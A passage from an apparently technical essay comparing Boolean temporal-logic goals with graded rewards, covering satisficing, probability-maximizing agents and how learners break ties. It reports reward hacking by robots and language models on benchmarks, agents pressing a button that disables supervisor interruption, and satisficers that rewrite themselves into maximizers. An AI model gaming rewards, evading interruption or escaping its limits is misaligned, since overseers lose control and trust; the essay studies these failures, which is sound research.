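This objection only partly carries over to Boolean goals. It has force when one option is better than another, but the designer of an agent may have no preference among the behaviours that satisfy a formula. The designer of the parcel robot does have one, since Hasty breaks a vase and gains nothing by it. Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, would distinguish settling for Hasty from giving up some good for the sake of a competing consideration, such as someone's rights. Tucker argues that the main objections to settling for less without such a consideration fail, but also finds no good argument for it. Permission also differs from inclination. Permitting a pointless murder is itself a serious mark against a moral theory, whereas an agent whose goal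 permits it to break a vase may never do so.

### Is the formula merely incomplete?

Defenders of Boolean goals can reply that if a bad behaviour satisfies the formula, the formula is incomplete. If the vase matters, the task should include "G not broken", and a robot that breaks the vase while carrying out "F delivered" has done what its designer asked.

This is correct for the vase, but someone still has to write the list of such clauses, and Armstrong's example suggests that the list could become long.

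The telephone example is harder to fix. Adding "F request" would make the robot fail when nobody calls, even if it did nothing wrong. The designer wants requests to remain possible, but linear temporal logic evaluates each run separately, so none of its formulas about requests and answers alone can express this. The designer could use a richer logic that can require that a run with a request exists, or add the proposition "connected" and require "G connected". The second option forbids unplugging the telephone but allows the robot to record a message telling callers to hang up.

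Repairs of this kind can also be fragile. One standard synthesis method requires the system to keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. This excludes a system that never answers if the guarantee is to answer at the next step, because the system breaks that guarantee as soon as it fails to answer. But Bloem and colleagues show that the loophole returns if the guarantee is only to answer eventually. No finite period of silence breaks that guarantee, so the system can stay silent until the environment breaks an assumption.

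Adding clauses to the formula doesn't fix the camera. If "clean" can be true while the floor is dirty, it can still be true in a longer formula. The designer has to fix the sensor or add a second measurement that the robot can't fool in the same way.

Another reply is that graded rewards omit things too. A reward of 1 per parcel ignores the vase, just as "F delivered" does, and a cleanliness score computed from the camera image also improves when the camera points at the ceiling. Unmentioned damage and false labels are therefore not unique to Boolean goals. A graded reward usually leaves fewer ties, but that helps little if the plan it selects is Hoarder.

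With the telephone, the two kinds of goal do lead to different behaviour. A graded goal that gives the robot 1 for each request it answers removes the reward for unplugging the telephone, but it rewards the robot for giving answers so poor that people have to call again.

Grading has a clearer advantage when an agent cannot do everything its designer wants. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system that must work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When 101 arrive, the assumption has failed and the formula holds whatever the system does, so the system may stop serving planes. Their first remedy gives a score of 2 to any behaviour that keeps the guarantees, and 1 to any behaviour that breaks them after the assumptions have failed. Serving every plane then scores higher than stopping, if the system can do it. If it can't, finer grades are needed to make serving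 most of the planes score higher than serving none.

A designer could write a fallback clause into the formula, such as serving at least 90 planes when too many arrive. But serving as many as possible requires ranking the outcomes, and a Boolean specification has only two ranks, satisfied and violated. Dropping the assumption and requiring the guarantees outright would not help when the system cannot serve all 101 planes. The original formula treats serving 100 of them and serving none as equally successful, and the new one would treat both as equal failures.

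## Does a Boolean goal remove the pressure to do more?

An agent with a Boolean goal can keep working for a very long time if it doubts whether it has succeeded. Suppose the goal is only to have a full cauldron. As defenders of Boolean goals point out, success has a maximum, so another bucket of water achieves nothing more once the cauldron is full. But the extra bucket may still make the agent slightly surer that the cauldron is full.

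### What agents trained on formulas pursue

Most researchers who train agents on temporal logic formulas train them to maximize the probability of satisfying the formula. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, as does the thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026). *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Maximum Probabilistic Satisfaction* (2020) contains a typical theorem: as a discount factor approaches 1, the policy with the highest expected return also has the highest satisfaction probability. Under this objective, a policy that succeeds with probability 0.9999 beats one that succeeds with probability 0.999, however much extra effort it takes, so the agent is not satisficing in Simon's sense.

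Some designers replace the Boolean verdict with a graded margin, such as the distance by which a robot clears an obstacle, because a margin gives the learner more feedback. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that maximizing such a score may not maximize the probability of satisfying the formula. Suppose one policy satisfies the formula with a margin of 10 in nine runs out of ten and narrowly fails in the tenth. Its average score is about 9, while a policy that always succeeds with a margin of 1 averages 1. Maximizing the average score therefore favors the less reliable policy, because the margin again rewards doing more than the formula requires.

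### The cauldron

In Disney's *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it keeps fetching water until the workshop floods. Arbital gives the broomstick a goal that looks very limited, with a utility of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by 1 pm and 0 otherwise. The broomstick maximizes expected utility, which equals the probability of meeting this goal because utility can only be 1 or 0.

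When the cauldron looks full, the probability that it is full is high but still below 1, because the broomstick's camera might be faulty or its memory corrupted. Under Cromwell's rule, a reasoner should never be completely certain of something that evidence could overturn. Another bucket therefore raises the probability slightly, and since the goal doesn't penalise extra buckets, pouring it scores higher than stopping. The same reasoning applies after each bucket.

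Nate Soares, then the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used the story in a talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares 2017). He stresses that the broomstick gets no points per bucket. Even if it is 99.9 per cent sure that the cauldron is full, it will use any spare resources to become surer, in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the same argument for an agent that must make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have ten, checking the count is always worth more to it than doing nothing. Similarly, in Yudkowsky's pink car example, an agent that maximizes the probability that at least one car is pink will turn all reachable matter into pink cars if doing so raises that probability even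 slightly.

In a made-up example, the broomstick's probability of success starts at 0.90, and each extra round of checking and topping up halves the remaining probability of failure. After n rounds, its probability of success is 1 − 0.1/2ⁿ, so each round adds half as much as the one before.

| Extra rounds | Probability of success | Gain from the latest round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | – |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
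| 2 | 0.975 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.9875 | 0.0125 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 0.9999999 | 0.0000001 |

The gains from further checking become tiny but never reach zero, and if checking carries no penalty, nothing offsets them. With a 1 pm deadline, the broomstick does as many rounds as it can fit in. There may be no best policy without a deadline. If the broomstick has to declare itself finished in order to succeed, one more round always beats stopping now, but checking for ever fails. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024) notes more generally that an optimal strategy for reaching a target need not exist when a decision process has infinitely many states.

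With a penalty for each round, the broomstick eventually stops. If the penalty is 0.001, on a scale where success is worth 1, it stops after six rounds, because the sixth gains about 0.0016 and the seventh would gain only about 0.0008. With a penalty of one millionth, it stops after 16. These numbers are small because the doubt shrinks quickly. If the doubt after n rounds were 0.1/(n + 1) instead, the same penalty of one millionth would allow 315 rounds.

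Discounting can also give the broomstick a reason to stop. Suppose the reward arrives when the broomstick declares itself finished, and shrinks by 1 per cent with each round. The broomstick then stops after three rounds, because a fourth would raise its chance of success by only about 0.6 per cent in relative terms. But if the reward always arrives at 1 pm and depends on the state of the cauldron at that time, discounting gives the broomstick no reason to stop early.

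### When the pressure ends

The argument holds only if the agent can always reduce its doubt about success but never remove it. In some models there is no such doubt. Suppose each attempt to fill the cauldron works with probability one half, and the broomstick succeeds only if it rings a bell when the cauldron is full. If it can see the water, it can keep pouring until the cauldron is full and then ring the bell. The probability that it never fills the cauldron is zero, so this policy succeeds with probability 1, and no further precaution can improve on it.

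If the broomstick cannot see the water, it has to decide in advance how many times to pour before ringing. After n attempts its chance of success is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so another attempt always raises it. Only what the broomstick can see has changed, and the number of possible states is still finite. Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj (2011), in *Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata*, study a general form of this problem, which asks whether fixed sequences of inputs can bring the chance of success arbitrarily close to 1. No algorithm can answer that for every such system, even if only one transition involves chance.

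In a finite model that the agent can observe fully, some policy always attains the highest satisfaction probability, so the improvements eventually end. Palasamudram and colleagues use the fact that only finitely many policies fix one action for each state, which leaves a definite gap between the best of these and the next best. But if the maximum is 0.97, a probability maximizer will still do whatever it takes to raise its chance from 0.96 to 0.97. The pressure disappears only where an undemanding policy already reaches the maximum, as when pouring and looking succeeds with probability 1.

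Even a very unlikely failure can remove this kind of certainty. Palasamudram and colleagues note that whether an agent can succeed with probability 1 from a given state depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. If the cauldron has a one-in-a-billion chance of cracking beyond repair at each attempt, no policy succeeds with probability 1, and it becomes worth building a machine that detects cracks.

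Board games and small grid worlds often resemble the model in which the broomstick can see the water. So do tasks such as writing a proof that passes a given checking program, since the agent can run the program and see the result. Delivering a parcel to the right person is different, because the robot has only evidence about who took it. A designer could remove nearly all the doubt by defining success as a reading on the robot's own sensor, but the robot could then succeed by fooling the sensor, as the cleaning robot does when it points its camera at the ceiling.

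Training adds a separate pressure, which fades as success becomes reliable. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples several answers to a question and compares their scores. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with a pass/fail reward, the model learns nothing from a question if all its answers pass or all fail. With eight answers per question, a model that succeeds half the time produces both passes and failures in 99 per cent of cases, but a model that succeeds 99 per cent of the time does so in only about 8 per cent. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the same effect as a weight on each question, which in GRPO is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) for a success rate of p.

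But a model can keep the habits it acquired before the updates faded. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a small language model rewarded during training only for correct answers and correct format. As training went on, the model used more words associated with checking, both before and after the correct answer first appeared in its working. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five models produced 41 to 52 per cent of their reasoning text after first reaching their final answer. According to *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), earlier research found that checks made after a candidate answer rarely change it.

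If the cauldron argument is right, we would expect an agent to behave this way if checking had no downside. But the behaviour is weak evidence for the argument, because the models may not be responding to any remaining doubt. Checking helps while they are working towards an answer, and they may simply continue once they have one.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) shows a different way that capping a reward can fail to help. Metoyer trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also earned a reward for relieving three simulated needs, capped at a total of 0.75 per episode. When Metoyer added an action that reset the needs directly, the agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Yet on all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, the agents could earn more than 0.75 by reaching the goal, so ignoring the task was never the best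 policy. Their behaviour stayed close to random, which suggests that they failed to learn rather than that they pursued the capped reward instead of the task. With a penalty of 0.1 for each use of the reset action, the agents learned the task in every run.

### Preferring the easier success

Ways of satisfying a formula usually differ in reliability, and a probability maximizer takes the most reliable one, as the parcel robot did when it locked the corridor. Suppose the help-desk robot can satisfy its formula with probability 0.95 by answering the telephone and 0.99 by unplugging it. Answering on some days and unplugging on others would give a probability between the two, so the robot unplugs the telephone every day.

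The robot would be safer here if it were more indifferent between answering and unplugging, although critics often present indifference as the danger. If the two were tied, a small penalty on unplugging would be enough to prevent it, whereas now the penalty has to exceed 0.04. The designer could also make answering more reliable, and the same robot would answer the telephone if answering succeeded with probability 0.995.

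Experiments with language models also support this. *Reward hacking* means getting a good score without doing the intended work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) offered models the same shortcuts in standard and hard versions of its tasks, but successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard versions and 12 on the standard ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts on the standard versions, but took them in 1.8 and 1.2 per cent of cases on the hard ones. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) varied the difficulty of Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding puzzle, and found that most models cheated more as the games became harder.

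*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. The rate of reward hacking fell from 70.7 per cent with 100 rows of data to 47.9 per cent with 100,000. The paper suggests this is because honest patterns are easier to learn from more data.

None of these experiments measured how likely the models thought each route was to succeed. Harder tasks also take longer, which gives a model more chances to come across a shortcut. A strict probability maximizer would take the surer route every time, not in 1 or 2 per cent of cases. The results suggest that the models tended towards easier successes but also had some resistance to shortcuts.

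### Settling for 95 per cent

A threshold satisficer has no incentive to keep adding extra rounds once it meets its threshold. In the cauldron table, one extra round reaches a threshold of 0.95, and the rule ranks no policy above that one.

Running 20 extra rounds or flooding the workshop would also satisfy the rule. Yudkowsky argues, with his pink car example, that many steps in a program's search can just as easily take the highest-ranking option as any acceptable one. A programmer who sorts the plans by reliability and takes the first has built a maximizer, even though the rule requires only 0.95. Other proposals, such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the better plans, specify more about how to choose a plan.

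Researchers in temporal logic have built threshold methods, though fewer than maximizing ones. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (2021) takes the desired probability as an input and uses a cautious estimate of the chance of finishing in time. Suppose each move towards the goal brings a robot one step closer with probability at least 0.9, and otherwise sets it back by at most one step. A robot three steps away with five moves left can still arrive after one setback, so its chance of arriving is at least 0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or about 0.92. With seven moves left, it can still arrive after two setbacks, and its chance is at least 0.97. If the threshold is 0.95, the estimate is high enough with seven moves left but not with five.

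When an agent only has to satisfy a formula with a set probability, it usually uses the remaining freedom to pursue another goal. *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (2024) has the agent switch between policies so that it can pursue a separate reward while keeping its chance of satisfying the formula high enough. Xuan and Wang's planner likewise gives up reliability above the threshold on one formula to make another more likely to be satisfied. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to language models by maximizing one objective while keeping others above set levels, and leaves open whether this reduces the harm from over-optimizing a reward. These agents satisfice on one goal and maximize another, so a threshold on the first does not limit how hard they pursue the second.

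A threshold also loses its effect if it is too close to the highest probability the agent can attain. For the help-desk robot, a threshold of 0.97 rules out answering the telephone, much as a threshold of 0.98 ruled out the parcel robot's Careful plan. No policy meets a threshold of 0.995, so the rule needs a fallback. If the fallback is to get as close as possible to the threshold, the robot is back to maximizing the probability of success.

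A designer may not know that maximum. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that no learning algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy after a fixed amount of experience if it knows nothing about the transition probabilities. The designer can more easily start from a policy they already like, measure how often it succeeds, and set the threshold somewhat below that rate. This at least keeps the intended behaviour among those the agent accepts.

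### Whether a satisficer stays a satisficer

In 2011 Armstrong argued, in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can often meet its threshold easily by becoming a maximizer. Unlike a satisficer, a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected score. Putting a maximizer in charge therefore gives an expected score at least as high as the satisficer would get, except where others punish maximizers. If the satisficer has a strategy that meets its threshold, it can also meet the threshold by becoming a maximizer that carries out the strategy. This is easier when the strategy is complicated and rewriting is simple.

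The title overstates what the argument proves. A satisficer that can meet its threshold without changing itself has no reason to prefer becoming a maximizer, although its rule permits the change. Whether it makes the change depends on which acceptable plan it finds first, and therefore on how easily it can rewrite itself. Filling a cauldron is surely easier than redesigning one's own software, but the redesign could be easier than a task that requires years of research.

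A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer has to become a maximizer to meet its target. Sally needs an expected score of at least 9 paperclips and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she declines. As a satisficer, she would accept the 9, so her expected score before the toss is 8.5, which is too low. If she became a maximizer, she would wait for the offer of 10, which raises her expected score to 9. The example also applies to Boolean goals if each paperclip represents a 10 per cent chance of success.

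Sally's threshold of 9 is exactly the highest expected score the game allows. With a threshold of 8.5, she could stay as she was. Even with a threshold of 9, she has to rewrite herself only because she judges each offer separately when it comes. Another commenter pointed out that a satisficer that chooses a whole strategy in advance could plan to decline the first offer. It would act as a maximizer in this game, but in games where several strategies met its threshold, it could still choose among them by its original rule.

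Other commenters thought Armstrong had defined satisficing badly. An agent that needs an expected score of 9 paperclips will accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ of them, because the average is 10. One commenter proposed capping the score at 9 before taking the average, which makes that gamble nearly worthless. Armstrong replied to this sort of proposal that an agent with a capped score is still a maximizer if it maximizes the average, so it would count its paperclips obsessively. A threshold on the probability of satisfaction avoids both problems. Success is never worth more than 1, so a tiny chance of an enormous success cannot meet the threshold, and the agent does not have to maximize anything, though it could still meet the threshold by creating a maximizer.

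Penalising the agent for making more than nine paperclips does not help. One reply in the discussion was that such an agent would take over the universe to build better ways of checking that there were exactly nine. Another suggestion was to penalise thinking and gathering information, so that the agent stops when the penalty for further improvement exceeds the gain. That gives it a reason to stop, as the penalty per round did for the broomstick, but the agent is again a maximizer with an extra term in its score.

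An agent that is forbidden to rewrite itself could still build a separate maximizer, or a dangerous machine that copies itself without maximizing anything. A ban on building such machines needs a definition that separates them from harmless devices like thermostats, which also push part of the world towards a target.

In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong describes an agent that does not directly become a maximizer. It accepts only policies whose expected score lies between a lower and an upper bound. Becoming a maximizer of that score would generally push the expected score above the upper bound, so the rule excludes it. In *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, the SatisfIA researchers study a related goal, in which the expected value of some variable must equal a target.

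Armstrong did not offer the agent as a practical design, and it has some strange properties, such as a possible incentive to avoid information. Suppose it accepts success probabilities between 0.90 and 0.95, and its plan has a probability of 0.92. Inspecting the cauldron would change that probability to 0.99 or 0.85, with equal chances. Both lie outside the range, so if the agent could not adjust its plan afterwards, it would do better not to look. Armstrong had met a similar problem in the 2011 discussion, when he considered requiring a satisficer never to let its expected score fall below the threshold. He noted that such an agent could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as the score was high enough, since no bad news could then reach it.

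An upper bound on the probability of success also fails to exclude extreme methods, because the agent can choose at random whether to use them. Suppose the permitted range is 0.95 to 0.98. The agent could build a nearly infallible maximizer with probability 0.97 and otherwise do nothing. Its chance of success would be about 0.97, which is within the range.

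## Which satisfying behaviour does a learner settle on?

Even when a rule accepts many policies, the agent must follow one of them. Armstrong's satisficer, for example, may do almost anything as long as it presses its button. Some writers try to predict what such an agent will do by counting the policies the rule accepts. Others train agents and observe which behaviour they adopt.

### Counting the options

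Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, define a satisficer as an agent that chooses uniformly at random among all options whose expected utility is at least some threshold. In their simplified game of Pac-Man, either a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or Pac-Man escapes and eats a cherry or an apple. They assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three endings in all six orders and set the threshold at 3. The endings worth 10 and 5 meet the threshold, so the satisficer picks each with probability one half.

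| Endings that pass | Orders of the utilities | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry and apple | 2 | 1 |
| Ghost and cherry | 2 | 0.5 |
| Ghost and apple | 2 | 0.5 |

For the satisficer, survival is more likely than death in two of the six orders, equally likely in four and less likely in none. Since the threshold treats 10 and 5 alike, this is in effect a Boolean goal with two satisfying outcomes. According to the paper's caption, two-thirds of the orders favour survival under each of four decision rules. This is true of the other three, including maximization, but not of the satisficer.

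The general result concerns a small set of options, A, and a larger set, B, that contains n copies of A. A copy is a part of B that can trade places with A without changing the overall set of options. In Pac-Man, A is death, B is the two fruits, and n is 2, because the ghost can trade places with the cherry or the apple. Turner and Tadepalli prove that, for any utility function, at least n times as many reorderings make a satisficer more likely to choose from B as make it more likely to choose from A. The proof swaps utilities to turn each reordering that favours A into n different ones that favour B. With a threshold of 3, two reorderings in Pac-Man favour the fruits and none favour death. With a threshold of 7, only the best ending passes, and the counts are four and two.

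The same result holds for maximizers, for agents that minimize utility, and for any other rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. In Pac-Man, a rule that doesn't depend on the endings' names must choose each ending a third of the time, on average over the six orders. Survival therefore has an average probability of two-thirds, both under a threshold of 3 and under maximization. By this measure, settling for "good enough" does not reduce the tendency to choose from the larger set.

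Turner and Tadepalli call that pull power-seeking, because an agent that stays alive keeps more options open. Keeping options open need not be harmful. Most players would want Pac-Man to avoid the ghost, and Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a map-making robot that ought to prevent its own deactivation.

The count also depends on how finely the modeller divides the outcomes. If the game recorded which of four ghosts had killed Pac-Man, there would be four ways to die and two to survive, and the same theorem would favour death. The parcel robot has a similar problem. With a threshold of 0.95 and a uniform choice among its five plans, it picks Careful one time in five. If we list 20 routes for Wanderer as separate plans, Careful's chance falls to one in 24, although the robot has not changed.

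Designers also do not choose goals by shuffling utilities. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that if such results rest on substantial assumptions about the agent's goals or environment, they give only limited support to the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals.

The behaviour also depends on whether the agent chooses among outcomes or among actions. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. An agent that randomly picked one of the screens reachable in 1,000 steps and then went there would almost certainly leave the first room, because far more screens lie beyond it. An agent that pressed buttons at random would behave quite differently. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. Most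 of the 10⁶⁰ action sequences in the button example were aimless for the same reason. A satisficer that chose among outcomes and could bring about any of them would be much more likely to do something elaborate.

Real learners fall somewhere in between, since they can choose only among behaviours they have found. DQN, an early deep-learning method for video games, never leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, although the game has many other screens.

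### Two routes across a frozen lake

Bacchiani's FrozenLake experiment looks at what a learner does when two routes are equally good. The full formula, with the reset rule as its last clause, is:

F goal and G not hole and G(act → F reset)

Here "act" stands for stepping on the activation square. Bacchiani identifies two eight-move routes. One crosses the activation square and then the reset square, while the other never touches the activation square. Both satisfy the formula with certainty and earn the same task reward.

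To find out whether the reset clause did any work on a successful run, Bacchiani borrows the vacuity test from model checking. Replacing "reset" with "false", as if resetting were impossible, gives a stricter formula:

F goal and G not hole and G not act

The route that avoids the activation square satisfies this too, so the reset clause was idle. The other route does not. The conditional vacuity score of a policy π is the share of its successful runs on which the clause was idle:

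V(π) = Pr(the trace satisfies the stricter formula, given that it satisfies the original).

A policy that never succeeds has no score. A high score may be due to the map, so Bacchiani computes the lowest score that any sufficiently reliable policy could get. On this map that minimum is zero, so nothing forces an agent to leave the clause idle.

Bacchiani trained agents 50 times with each of three rewards: the sparse acceptance reward, a shaped version that also rewards progress, and a task reward that ignores the formula. Bacchiani then calculated each learned policy's excess vacuity, which is its vacuity score minus the average score of the other learned policies that were about equally successful.

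| Training reward | Mean excess vacuity | 95% interval | Runs that left the clause idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance only | +0.237 | +0.145 to +0.325 | 44 of 50 |
| Shaped | −0.165 | −0.270 to −0.060 | 24 of 50 |
| Task | −0.073 | −0.190 to +0.033 | 28 of 49 |

The last two counts are inferred from the averages. The map is deterministic, so a policy that always takes its preferred action follows a single route and scores either 0 or 1. Given 44 idle runs under acceptance-only reward, 24 and 28 are the counts that reproduce the other figures. One run with the task reward never satisfied the formula, so it has no score.

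Learners with the shaped reward split almost evenly between the two kinds of route, as did those with the task reward. Learners with the acceptance-only reward were the exception, avoiding the activation square in 88 per cent of runs. Excess vacuity compares learners with one another, so the negative figure for the shaped reward does not mean that learners with that reward favoured the square.

### Different habits from the same optimum

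The acceptance-only and shaped rewards have exactly the same optimal policies. The shaped reward adds a bonus at each step equal to the change in a quantity called the potential, written Φ, which depends on how close the run is to satisfying the formula. When we add up the bonuses over a whole run, the intermediate values cancel:

total bonus = Φ(end of the run) − Φ(start of the run).

The agent cannot affect the starting value of Φ. Φ ends at one value if the run satisfies the formula and at a lower value if it does not. The expected total reward is therefore c + k × (satisfaction probability), where c and k are constants and k is positive, so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. For example, suppose acceptance gives a reward of 1, and Φ starts at 0 and ends at 2 after a success or 0 after a failure. The total reward is then 3 for a success and 0 for a failure, so the expected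 total is three times the satisfaction probability.

An exact planner would find the same tie under either reward, so the gap between 44 runs and 24 must come from the learning process. Inspecting the objective would not reveal it.

This also means that deleting the reset clause, retraining the agent and comparing the results can be misleading about whether the clause influenced training. Bacchiani proves that when every trace satisfying a strong formula also satisfies a weak one, any policy that satisfies the strong formula with probability 1 is optimal for both, whether the reward is acceptance-only or shaped.

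Every run of the policy satisfies the strong formula, so every run also satisfies the weak one. The policy therefore satisfies both formulas with probability 1, the maximum. The shaped reward ranks policies in the same order as satisfaction probability, so the policy is also optimal under that reward.

On FrozenLake, the weak formula is "F goal and G not hole". Both eight-move routes are certain to satisfy it and the original strong formula, so both are optimal with or without the reset clause. An agent that switched routes after the clause was deleted might only have broken the tie differently. The theorem requires a policy that is certain to satisfy the strong formula. If the best available policy satisfied it only nine times in ten, deleting a clause could change which policies are optimal.

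Similar problems are common in published work. Bacchiani examined 173 task specifications containing 4,526 parts that one could try to weaken. Only 631 parts passed basic checks on whether weakening them would give a meaningful comparison.

A formula does steer the learner when it accepts one behaviour and rejects another. In another FrozenLake experiment, one formula required a visit to the activation square and the other forbade it. Bacchiani trained 50 agents on each with acceptance-only reward, and every agent learned to satisfy its own formula. A designer who cares which route the agent takes can therefore specify it in the formula, and the learner's habits determine only the choices the formula leaves open.

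### The same test in other small worlds

FrozenLake is the only one of Bacchiani's environments where the reward affected which of several equally successful behaviours the agent learned. In the others, the reward either made no difference to how agents satisfied the formula or affected whether they satisfied it at all.

| World | Requirement | Acceptance only | Shaped | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
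| OfficeWorld | Collect coffee and mail in either order, then go to the office | Always succeeds, with each order in roughly half the runs | Same | Same |
| Taxi | After a maintenance warning, visit the maintenance point | Never triggers the warning | Same | Same |
| Safe Interruptibility | Reach the goal without pressing the button that disables interruption | Avoids the button in 50 of 50 runs | Avoids it in 50 of 50 | Presses it in 47 of 50 |
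| Absent Supervisor | Avoid punishable behaviour even when the supervisor is away | Satisfaction probability 0.5 in all runs | 1 in all runs | 0.5 in all runs |
| Whisky and Gold | Reach the gold without drinking whisky, which makes later moves unreliable | Learned in 50 of 50 runs | Learned in 50 of 50 | Learned in 27 of 50 |

In OfficeWorld, the agents' choices look random. They succeeded in every run, and which errand they did first varied but did not depend on the reward. A learner can therefore break a tie without any consistent tendency. In Taxi, all the agents avoided the maintenance warning, so their success is not evidence of what they would do after one.

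Safe Interruptibility is the clearest case in which a formula prevented harm that the task reward encouraged. The task reward made it worthwhile to press a button that stops a supervisor from interrupting the agent. Agents trained on the formula left the button alone and satisfied the formula with probability 0.5, the highest possible given the environment's randomness. In a simulated water tank, the policy that earns the most task reward satisfies the formula less reliably, whereas agents trained on the formula satisfied it almost every time.

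However, the learner left the button alone because the formula included the clause "G not button_pressed", not because the goal was Boolean. If the formula had been just "F goal", and disabling interruption had made reaching the goal more likely, a probability maximizer would have pressed the button too.

In Absent Supervisor, the acceptance-only and shaped rewards have the same optimal policies, as before, but only the agents with the shaped reward found one. The split was starker in two larger grid worlds. Acceptance-only reward produced no satisfying policy in 28 runs on one grid and 11 on the other, even with up to two million training episodes, while the shaped reward succeeded every time. These failures show that a learner can end up far from the optimum of its objective, but not which satisfying policy it would favour, since it found none.

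All these worlds are small enough for the learner to store a separate estimate for every situation, and for Bacchiani to compute the true optimum. The learner still tended towards the idle clause when the reward was ten times larger or smaller. Whether anything similar happens in large neural networks is an open question.

Vacuous behaviour is not necessarily harmful, either. The formula G(spill → F mopped) requires a cleaning robot to mop up anything it spills. A robot that never spills anything satisfies this vacuously, which is a good outcome for its owner. The help-desk formula G(request → F answer) has the same form, but there the vacuous solution is to unplug the telephone. The vacuity score is 1 in both cases, so someone has to know whether the triggering event is welcome to tell them apart. Bacchiani advises engineers to prefer the policy that exercises the clause, or to add tests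 that force the trigger, because an agent that has never met the condition has not shown how it would respond. It makes sense to test whether the cleaning robot mops up a spill, but preferring the policy that exercises the clause would mean choosing a robot that spills things.

### How a simple learner breaks a tie

Bacchiani's agents use Q-learning, which keeps an estimated value for each action in each situation and adjusts the estimates after every step. Each agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one.

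A learner's initial value estimates can decide which action it keeps. *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation* (2020) gives an example with two actions, one worth 0.1 and the other worth 1. The learner starts with both estimates at zero, always takes the action with the higher estimate, and breaks ties at random. If it takes the worse action first, which happens half the time, that action's estimate rises above zero and the learner never tries the better one. If both actions were worth 1, like two routes that satisfy the same formula, the learner would always keep whichever it tried first.

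If the estimates started well above 1, each action would turn out worse than expected, and the learner would try the other. Occasional random moves also help it discover alternatives. If one action is better, the learner eventually notices and switches to it, but it has no reason to switch to one that is just as good.

A learner's initial value estimates may also help explain why shaped and acceptance-only rewards lead to different behaviours. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) analyses a task in which a bonus like Bacchiani's speeds up learning, and attributes the benefit to how optimistic or pessimistic those estimates are rather than to random exploration. Depending on the estimates, the amount of practice needed grows either moderately or exponentially with the length of the task.

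Another possible cause is that a wandering agent is more likely to succeed by accident on some routes than on others. Suppose that out of 100 random walks that reach the goal safely, 50 cross the activation square, and only 10 of those go on to the reset square. Sixty walks then satisfy the formula, and 50 of them avoid the activation square. The learner's first success would usually be a walk that avoids the activation square, and the learner would tend to keep that route.

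These numbers are invented, and the experiment suggests that this explanation is incomplete. The task reward did not include anything for resetting, yet 49 of the 50 agents trained on it satisfied the formula, including about 21 that crossed the activation square. On this map, the efficient routes across that square mostly seem to pass the reset square anyway.

Even the rule for breaking exact ties can matter. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares learners that break ties at random, in favour of the first action listed, or in favour of the last. Every learner has several goals and keeps a separate estimate for each. In the paper's example, the same first action can lead to results of (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1). A learner that switches between the two at random ends up with an estimate in between, such as (7, −3, −3), which matches neither. The tie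 at the later step therefore distorted the earlier choice, and the learner with random tie-breaking settled on a worse policy in the overwhelming majority of trials across a wide range of settings.

Discounting favours the shorter of two routes that would otherwise tie. Bacchiani's agents do not discount, however, and the two highlighted FrozenLake routes are equally long.

### Learners that start from a trained model

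Developers rarely train a language model or a large robot controller on a task from scratch. They start from a model that already tends to behave in particular ways, and train it with policy-gradient methods such as GRPO, which make high-scoring behaviours more likely. There is a more definite theory of which successful behaviour these learners settle on.

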